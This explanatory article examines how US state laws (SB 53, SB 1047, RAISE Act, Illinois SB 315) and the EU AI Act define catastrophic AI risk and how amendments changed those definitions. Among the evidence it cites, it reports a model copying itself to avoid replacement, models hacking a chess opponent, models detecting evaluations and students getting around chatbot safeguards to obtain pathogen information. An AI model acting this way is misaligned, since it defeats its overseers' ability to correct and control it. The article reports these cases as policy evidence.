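# Which catastrophic risks AI laws cover, and how amendments changed them

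## What is a catastrophic-risk provision, and how do amendments change it?

A catastrophic-risk provision is the part of an AI law that requires companies building the most capable AI models to guard against rare, very large disasters. Typical examples are a pathogen that someone makes with a model's help and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such provisions since September 2025, starting with California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act has related provisions, and several proposals in the US Congress would add federal ones. Legislators rewrote each enacted text before its duties began, in New York's case after the governor had signed it.

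Most AI legislation in the American states regulates "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools on customers or job applicants. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, singled out SB 53 because it instead regulates the companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Frontier models and training computation

All three state laws apply to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a broad set of data and designs for general use, so that people can adapt it to many tasks.

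Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, to improve its outputs. The threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications used in training. Engineers often estimate this total by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Under the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning by the developer also counts towards the total.

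The 10^26 figure is the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) mistakenly wrote "operations per second" in its analysis of SB 53. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 30,000 such chips working together would need about 39 days. Both would count as the same amount of training under the law.

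Legislators use training computation as a rough proxy for danger because a developer can work out the number before training starts, and because the models that took the most computation have generally been the most capable. As training becomes more efficient, the committee noted, a developer may need less computation to build a model capable of catastrophe. A law's coverage depends heavily on the number chosen. The EU presumes systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A fixed threshold can also cover more models over time without any amendment. In July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful", with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

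### Why catastrophes get separate treatment

Bias, invasions of privacy and consumer fraud are already happening, so legislators can study cases, but they have little evidence about mass-casualty harms. The Assembly committee's analysis called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts prepared. A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

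There is also a practical reason for separate rules. If a hiring tool discriminates, a court can order the employer who used it to pay compensation. But compensation is a poor remedy for an epidemic, and the person who released the pathogen may be dead or abroad. The developer is the one party that could have tested the model beforehand. Catastrophic-risk provisions therefore tend to place duties on the company that trains the model, and to apply them before any harm occurs.

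Governor Gavin Newsom of California disputed part of this reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt, in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting, and wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. One of the committee's own examples partly supports him. In 2022 researchers took an AI system for designing drugs, changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours had 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. Such a specialised system falls outside the definition of a frontier model. The findings in the enacted SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may call for further legislation.

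### The four parts of a provision

A catastrophic-risk provision has to specify the harm it covers, the developers it applies to, the duties it imposes and how those duties are enforced.

A definition of catastrophic harm needs a threshold (such as a number of deaths), a route by which the model leads to the harm, and a standard for how much the model must have contributed. The state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of three listed routes.

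Whether a law covers a developer usually depends on both the computation used to train its models and its revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer and has some duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is a large frontier developer and has many more.

The duties range from mild to severe. A law can require a developer to publish its safety plans, report accidents, admit an outside auditor or hold back a dangerous model. SB 53 is towards the mild end. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but the developer largely decides what it contains.

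Enforcement provisions set who may act against a violation and how much the violator may have to pay. The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives injured people no new right to sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

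An invented clause shows how much hangs on each part:

> A developer shall not release an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the model creates an unreasonable risk of killing 100 or more people. The attorney general may seek a penalty of up to $10 million.

Suppose a company with $90 million in revenue trains a model above the threshold, and its own tests show that the model could cut power to a city's hospitals without human direction. The law prohibits the company from releasing the model.

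Any of four amendments could weaken the clause without changing the headline. Adding "by helping to create a biological weapon" after "people" would let the company release the model, because the clause would no longer cover a blackout. Inserting "with annual revenue above $500 million" after "developer" would also exempt the company, but not a richer rival with an identical model. A third amendment could replace the ban with a duty to publish an assessment of the risk, which would let the company sell the model if it disclosed what it found. A fourth could keep the ban but cut the penalty to $10,000, which may be too little to deter the company from releasing the model illegally.

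Amendments often change several parts of a provision at once, widening it in some ways and narrowing it in others. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 53 that set the harm threshold at more than 100 deaths. By September, that figure had fallen to 50, which widened the law, but the revenue threshold for the fullest duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million, making the law narrower in that respect.

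### How a text changes on its way to becoming law

In California most of the bargaining happens before the final vote. The legislator who wrote a bill can change it through author amendments, often to soften opposition, and a committee can demand amendments as a condition of letting the bill through. If the second house amends a bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The Senate had passed an earlier text of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. The Assembly amended it on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, and the Senate concurred by 29 to 8 on 13 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The Assembly committee that heard the bill between those dates warned that some groups on its lists of supporters and opponents might not have had time to update their positions, so the lists are weak evidence of what those groups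 thought of the final wording.

The governor of California must then accept or veto the bill as written, but a veto can influence later legislation. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, and SB 53 drew on its report.

New York's governor has more bargaining power. The legislature customarily holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which for a contentious bill can mean late December. In the meantime, the governor can negotiate changes called chapter amendments. The governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second bill making the agreed changes. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* estimated that Governor Kathy Hochul had done this with roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. No rule requires lawmakers to pass the second bill, but they have never tested what happens if they don't.

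New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers adopt changes to it, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The second bill repealed the first bill's article and replaced it with a new one. "The RAISE Act" therefore refers to two quite different texts, and commentary from 2025 usually describes the repealed one.

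A bill's number is not a reliable guide to its contents, because an amendment can replace the text and keep the number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* did this, replacing everything after the enacting clause, the formula that opens a statute.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three then settle the differences in meetings called trilogues. The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. The tier for models with systemic risk took shape in the last round of talks, which ended in December 2023.

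On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which members of Congress often circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its pre-emption clause would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the sponsors took the material on advanced models out of the draft and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

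### Who does the bargaining

A bill's "sponsor" can be the legislator who carries it, such as Senator Scott Wiener for both California bills or Assemblymember Alex Bores for the RAISE Act. In California, the word can also mean an outside organisation that promotes the bill. SB 53 had three of these: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Safety groups generally press for wider coverage and firmer duties, but they too have to decide when a weakened bill is still worth backing.

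Developers take different positions on AI laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. Some also write legislation themselves. When a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked in October 2026, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

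Trade associations represent many companies, often including many outside AI. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce registered as "oppose unless amended", a formal position that in effect opens a negotiation over the bill's text. Governors act last, and everyone else drafts with their likely objections in mind.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three leading federal proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. It found that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would pre-empt stronger state laws. The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

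| Text | Main dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal April 2021; political agreement December 2023 | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Veto September 2024 | Dead |
| California SB 53 | Signature 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature 19 December 2025; chapter amendment 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
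| Illinois SB 315 | Signature 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Introduction 23 July 2026; revised version by early December 2026 | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Outline 19 November 2026; discussion draft early December 2026 | Draft for comment |
| MONITOR Act (Congress) | Announcement early December 2026 | Proposal |

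## Which catastrophes do the state laws name, and which do they leave out?

California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. The definition determines which dangers a large frontier developer must discuss in its frontier AI framework and report on when it releases a model, but it does not require the developer to remove them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in its briefing *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. The company must still do whatever its own framework promises.

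Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
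- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the chapter amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats this definition with trivial changes, such as spelling out "fifty". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, does the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two. The laws differ more in where they apply. New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such express limit, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

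Only California has a second version of the definition, for whistleblowers. It refers to "foundation models" instead of "frontier models", so the law also protects a frontier developer's safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger from a model below the 10^26 threshold.

### How likely and how large the harm must be

None of the three laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. If a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is material, because its probability is low but the loss would be so great.

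*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. The state laws put a number only on severity. Developers may not supply the probability either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that their own thresholds tend to describe what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm.

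Since the definition concerns a risk, it can apply before anyone is harmed. It can also apply before a model is released, because it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. For example, a developer may create a catastrophic risk just by storing an unreleased model on poorly protected servers, where thieves could copy it.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) paraphrases the test as whether the model "could cause" the harm, which is narrower than the statutory wording. It is unclear how large the model's contribution must be.

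In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that other firms routinely adapt models in ways that could increase the risk. They asked legislators to exempt developers from duties over models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The enacted law has no such exemption, so a developer may still have contributed materially if a stranger removes its model's safeguards and then misuses it. New York's act does preserve a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible.

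The casualty threshold is 51 people, and deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it. "Serious injury" has no definition. The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, so destroyed data can count as well as destroyed buildings. Lost wages and medical bills less clearly count as property.

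These figures are low by some standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers use "catastrophic" for unlikely, severe losses from roughly the hundreds of millions of dollars upwards, and predicts that private insurers will cope with AI catastrophes up to the low tens of billions. Academic thresholds can be far higher. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, and three million would be almost 60,000 times the statutory figure for deaths. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that industry representatives have complained that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk too broadly, and the numbers alone give that complaint some support.

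The phrase "a single incident" narrows what the laws cover, but they don't define it or set a time limit. An epidemic that starts with one release would probably be one incident even if the deaths took a year. But the laws give no rule for adding up related events, such as a thousand break-ins by the same self-spreading program.

### The three routes to harm

The weapons route applies even if a human is in charge throughout. In its analysis, the committee said that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a new one. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students took an hour to get around chatbots' safeguards and identify four potential pandemic pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to make them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders.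 The exercise did not test whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

The weapons route does not cover conventional explosives, although Chin notes that some lists put them alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would not apply, for example, if a model gave expert help with a truck bomb that killed 200 people.

The autonomous-crime route covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Because software cannot be prosecuted, the test is whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it. This test is hard to apply to crimes that depend on a state of mind. Suppose a hospital group lets a model set drug doses unchecked, and an error kills 60 patients in one night. Murder generally requires an intention to kill or extreme recklessness, so a doctor who made an honest mistake would not be guilty of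 it. The deaths therefore probably fall outside the definition, even though the model acted alone and killed more than 50 people. The route also covers a "cyberattack", a term the laws do not define.

The loss-of-control clause covers a model that evades the control of its developer "or user". A model that a customer cannot stop would meet this condition even if the developer could still switch it off, but the risk must also be one of mass harm.

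The committee relied on laboratory evidence for this route. In one experiment, a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer intended for its successor. In another, models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. Neither experiment hurt anyone, and the committee acknowledged that experts disagree about how much danger the results indicate. Such tests may also understate the problem. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the report of Newsom's working group, that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them.

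### What the laws exclude

The laws exclude risks from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation ...". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives out the same information. But if someone posts the chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, the developer could argue that the website is now a public source. The laws do not address that possibility.

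The exclusion for lawful federal government activity would cover, for example, an authorised military cyber operation. It does not cover foreign governments, state agencies or unlawful federal acts. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a chemical plant uses a frontier model to write shift reports, and separate control software fails and causes an explosion, the explosion would not count as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

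A separate clause in each law excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in a company's share price, however large, does not count towards the $1 billion.

### Seven invented cases

Each case below involves a large frontier developer with a model above the threshold. In the first six, the developer's tests before release showed a real chance of the events described, so the result depends on the rest of the definition. The results are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree.

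| Case | Harm | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes and releases a modified virus, using a protocol that the model devised and nobody has published | 400 deaths | Yes | Expert-level help with a biological weapon |
| A novice does the same with a method that the model repeats from a published paper | 400 deaths | No | The information is already public |
| A gang attacks a payment network with malware that the model wrote, and approves every step | $2 billion in destroyed data | No | Humans supervise the attack |
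| A model acting alone cheats 4 million people out of $500 each over a year | $2 billion in stolen money | Arguable | It may not be a single incident |
| Investors sell software shares after seeing what a new model can do | $300 billion fall in share values | No | Lost equity does not count |
| A political party uses the model to run 10 million fake accounts and wins an election | No deaths or property damage | No | Neither the harm nor the method is listed |
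| A developer hands most of its AI research to a model | None so far | Arguable | It depends on the risk of evading control |

In a harder pathogen case, between the two in the table, the facts are all public but scattered across 40 papers, and the model combines them into one working protocol. A developer could argue that the information was already accessible, but the protocol is not in "a substantially similar form" to any of the papers, and the committee's comparison with a search engine suggests that legislators had this kind of synthesis in mind. The argument for coverage is stronger if the model also works out why the novice's first three attempts failed, because no earlier publication could contain that advice.

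Whether the definition covers the cyberattack depends largely on how closely the gang supervises the model. If the gang names a target on Friday, leaves the model to work alone and finds on Monday that it has wiped the network, there was probably no meaningful supervision, and the definition applies. Checking in twice a day would make the case arguable. The wording does not distinguish between responsible and criminal supervisors, so close supervision by the gang would keep the attack outside the definition, even if the attack also shut down hospitals and killed 60 people. Supervision would make no difference if the same gang used the model to make a nerve agent.

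The thefts clearly satisfy the autonomous-crime route, which includes theft by false pretences, but each is only $500, far below the $1 billion threshold. If one copy of the model ran the whole fraud as a single scheme, the attorney general could argue that the scheme was the incident. That would be much harder to argue if 10,000 unconnected customers each had an AI agent that stole $200,000, because those thefts would also total $2 billion but would have no common event.

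Share prices can also fall because of an attack that the definition does cover. If a model acting alone destroys $1.2 billion worth of a company's data and the company's shares lose $50 billion in value, the data loss alone passes the threshold. If the data were worth $800 million, the attack would not reach it, despite a total loss of $50.8 billion.

The state laws would not cover political manipulation even if riots followed the election and killed 80 people. The deaths would meet the casualty threshold, but persuading voters is not one of the three routes the laws list. The laws could apply if the party tried to shut the accounts down and the model kept them running, since the model would then be evading its user's control.

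In the AI research case, the definition can apply even though no incident has occurred, because it requires only a risk. But automating research is not one of the routes it lists. The definition probably applies if the developer's tests show that the model disables monitoring of the successors it trains and the developer can foresee one of those successors causing mass harm, but probably not if the only known effect is faster progress.

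This leaves a gap in knowledge as well as in law. Bommasani and colleagues reported significant uncertainty about how developers' internal use of AI could affect the pace of AI development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses different methods for misuse and automated AI research. The state laws use one definition for both, although a large developer's framework must also cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use.

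### Marginal risk and the reason for a short list

The working group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society is used to from earlier technology such as search engines. The committee said the definition in SB 53 applied that advice. In its view, each of the three routes involves a capability that used to require expert knowledge.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to calculate marginal risk. Analysts first use historical frequencies, past cases and expert opinion to estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI language models. They then repeat the estimate with the models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 3 in 1,000 with it. Expected deaths rise from two a year to six, so the marginal risk is four deaths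 a year.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor and colleagues, applied the idea to models that anyone can download. According to the summary of their method in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), an analyst first identifies a threat, then examines the risk and the defences that exist without such models. The next steps are to look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. The added risk can change as defences change. If DNA suppliers start to screen every order, for example, the same model adds less risk than before.

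The state laws do not require any of these calculations. They reflect the idea mainly in the words "expert-level" and the exclusion for public information. Leaving the calculations out may be reasonable, because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers share no baseline. It noted that companies also compare their models with those of competitors. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

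Comparing a model with other AI models has another danger, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a "slippery slope". If a model has ten successors, each 10% riskier than the one before, each looks acceptable by comparison, but the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the original. The public-information exclusion largely avoids this problem because it does not accept another foundation model as the alternative source.

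Marginal risk suits biological weapons and sophisticated hacking, where expertise used to be a barrier, better than some of the other listed routes. Theft and extortion have never required much expertise, but software can now commit them without a person. For loss of control, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that there is no baseline, since there is no equivalent without AI. All of the risk is then marginal, so the test cannot separate a serious danger from a trivial one.

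The test also doesn't explain what legislators left out. The definition omits political manipulation, even though AI adds to that danger by the committee's own account. In its analysis, the committee cited studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, particularly when the chatbots had personal information about their audience, and warned that large-scale manipulation could undermine democratic institutions.

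A likelier explanation is that the list matches what developers already test. Chin says leading AI companies typically base their capability assessments on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. SB 53 relies on developers to assess themselves under their own frameworks, which is easier to require where tests exist. The working group never proposed this list of three. It left AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse to other research.

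### The case against the short list

Chin analyses three catastrophic risks besides the ones companies usually test for: gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Gradual loss of control means people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This might happen without any identifiable incident or any model evading anyone. Chin also argues that analysts neglect second-order effects, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment.

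Harms like these can far exceed the statutory thresholds and still not count. If AI systems displaced a million workers who each lost $60,000 a year, the total would be $60 billion a year, or 60 times the property threshold. But lost wages are probably not property, and the losses would not come from a single incident or through a route the laws list.

The state laws also leave out some sudden harms. The committee warned that if healthcare and finance come to depend on a few frontier models, one flaw could cause failures across a whole sector. The laws would not cover such a flaw even if it corrupted $3 billion worth of bank records in an afternoon. The damage would be large enough and would come from one incident, but a malfunction is neither a cyberattack nor a theft, and the model would not have evaded control. SB 1047 defined the harms it covered more broadly, and the European Union's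 code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

The narrower approach has a reasonable defence. Before release, a developer can test whether its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a protected network, but no test could show how much one model among many will contribute to unemployment or political division over the next decade. If the definition included those harms, developers would not know what to assess, and courts would have little basis for deciding whether a particular model had materially contributed to them.

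That defence is persuasive for slow and cumulative harms. It is weaker for election manipulation, which has an identifiable operator and a date, and weakest for the $2 billion cyberattack that a gang directs. The cyberattack's damage comes from one incident, developers already test for hacking ability, and the findings at the start of SB 53 list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that prompted the law. The attack still falls outside the definition because a human approved each step.

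## How did amendments reshape California's first bill, SB 1047?

SB 1047 would probably have covered that cyberattack. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Legislators then amended it five times between 5 June and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Not all of those amendments weakened the bill, and both houses approved the final version at the end of August.

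### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), started from what a model could do. A "hazardous capability" was the ability to enable any of four harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
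- at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million in damage by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

"Critical harm" was already in the bill, but only as a cross-reference to this list.

The phrase "significantly more difficult" added a marginal-risk test to the definition. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. With that phrase, the bill might not cover the robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors had meant to exempt only information that anyone could find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the phrase with an exemption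 for publicly accessible information. It admitted that this was imperfect, since the information online might itself have come from an advanced AI.

The committee dropped the term "hazardous capability" at the same time and presented the change as tidying, since the bill had been using two terms for one idea. The change also had some effect on developers' duties, which after June depended on whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing the harm. For example, a model that contains the information needed to make a pathogen has the capability, but it may not pose an unreasonable risk if it reliably refuses to explain and runs only on its developer's servers.

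Other changes that month strengthened the bill. The committee added "mass casualties" to the clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous crime, which had covered only monetary damage. Before that, a cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people and did $50 million in damage could have qualified only under the clause for other threats.

The committee also removed an exemption. Under the introduced bill, a developer could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training, which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. Wiener later renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and relaxed the test to "reasonable assurance". The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers needed the determination before they could train a model, but could not test the model until they had trained it. This overstated the problem,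 because a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it adopted the required safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. But the committee agreed that it was confusing to judge a model that did not yet exist. Partly because of the Chamber's complaint, it broadened the bill by requiring every developer of a covered model to carry out a risk assessment.

Under the introduced text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee worried that this wording only required them to try, so it replaced it with a plain prohibition. It also removed a parallel instruction not to begin training such a model. By August the prohibition also covered a developer's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that found its model too dangerous to release could not have used it for other research.

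### The final definition

The table compares SB 1047 as introduced with the version that reached Governor Newsom (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) and with SB 53, the bill's successor.

| Route | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties for weapons; $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes | Mass casualties for weapons; mass casualties or $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
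| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | On critical infrastructure, if the model conducts them or gives precise instructions | On any target, but only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Any crime, committed autonomously | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
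| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Other harms | Of comparable severity | Grave harms of comparable severity | None |

SB 53 lacks SB 1047's "precise instructions" wording and catch-all clause for other grave harms, and it sets a damage threshold twice as high. It is more specific about casualties, because SB 1047 never said how many people had to be harmed to count as "mass casualties".

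SB 1047's cyberattack clause could have applied to the gang that wipes $2 billion worth of data from a payment network, regardless of who was supervising the model. A payment network probably counts as critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on, among other things, the state's economic security. A court would still have had to decide whether malware written by the model amounts to "precise instructions", but code is a very precise form of instruction. The clause would not have covered a supervised attack on a film studio, however large the losses, or a general tutorial on hacking.

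The residual clause could have covered some of the other disasters that SB 53 omits. If a model gave expert help with a truck bomb that killed 200 people, the deaths would be comparable to those from a listed weapon. It is less clear whether the clause would have covered a malfunction that corrupted $3 billion worth of bank records, and even less clear for a manipulated election, which is not obviously a harm to "public safety and security". This uncertainty was a drawback of the clause, because developers cannot easily test for unspecified harms.

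### The $100 million condition

The introduced bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform about as well as those. On 5 June, Wiener removed the performance test and limited the bill to models above the 10^26 threshold whose training computation also cost more than $100 million at market prices.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this "severely weakens" the bill. Computation gets cheaper, so a fixed sum buys more of it each year. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million on newer chips. At that price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. If prices halved, it could use about 2.9 × 10^26. The bill, which before this change would have covered more models as training methods improved, would now cover fewer as computation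 got cheaper.

The change narrowed the set of developers the bill covered and left the list of harms as it was. Mowshowitz blamed the change on industry lobbying and false claims about the bill's reach, but he conceded that its practical effect might be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million anyway. The change also made it very hard to argue that the bill threatened academics or small businesses.

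The privacy committee later allowed a state body to revise the computation threshold from 2027, but not the dollar threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, lowering the computation threshold to 5 × 10^25 would not have covered any more models, because a model of that size would cost $35 million to train, which is below the dollar threshold.

### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

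On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sues a company for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. The company argued that nobody yet knew what the best precautions were. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and Anthropic had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product.

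Anthropic preferred a deterrence approach, in which developers would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. If a catastrophe followed and a defect in the plan had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted AI developers, who can train a model to refuse, with the manufacturer of a terrorist's laptop, who has no realistic way to prevent the attack.

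The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that thinks the danger is imaginary. Anthropic saw it as an advantage of deterrence that companies could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but doing so would also put other people at risk.

Wiener adopted many of the proposals in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

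**The standard of care.** Earlier versions required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. Anthropic objected to the state enforcing that standard in advance, and asked that the quality of a company's protocol count in deciding whether the company had taken "reasonable care". The final bill used reasonable care, which Calvin described as the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A court would consider how good the protocol was, whether the developer had followed it and how it compared with rivals' protocols. A developer could therefore defend itself partly by showing that its protocol was no worse than its rivals', though none of these factors was conclusive.

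This change relaxed the developer's duties without removing any harm from the list. Anthropic did not get the freedom it wanted over the content of protocols, which the bill still prescribed in detail. The bill also still prohibited a developer from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained, even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution.

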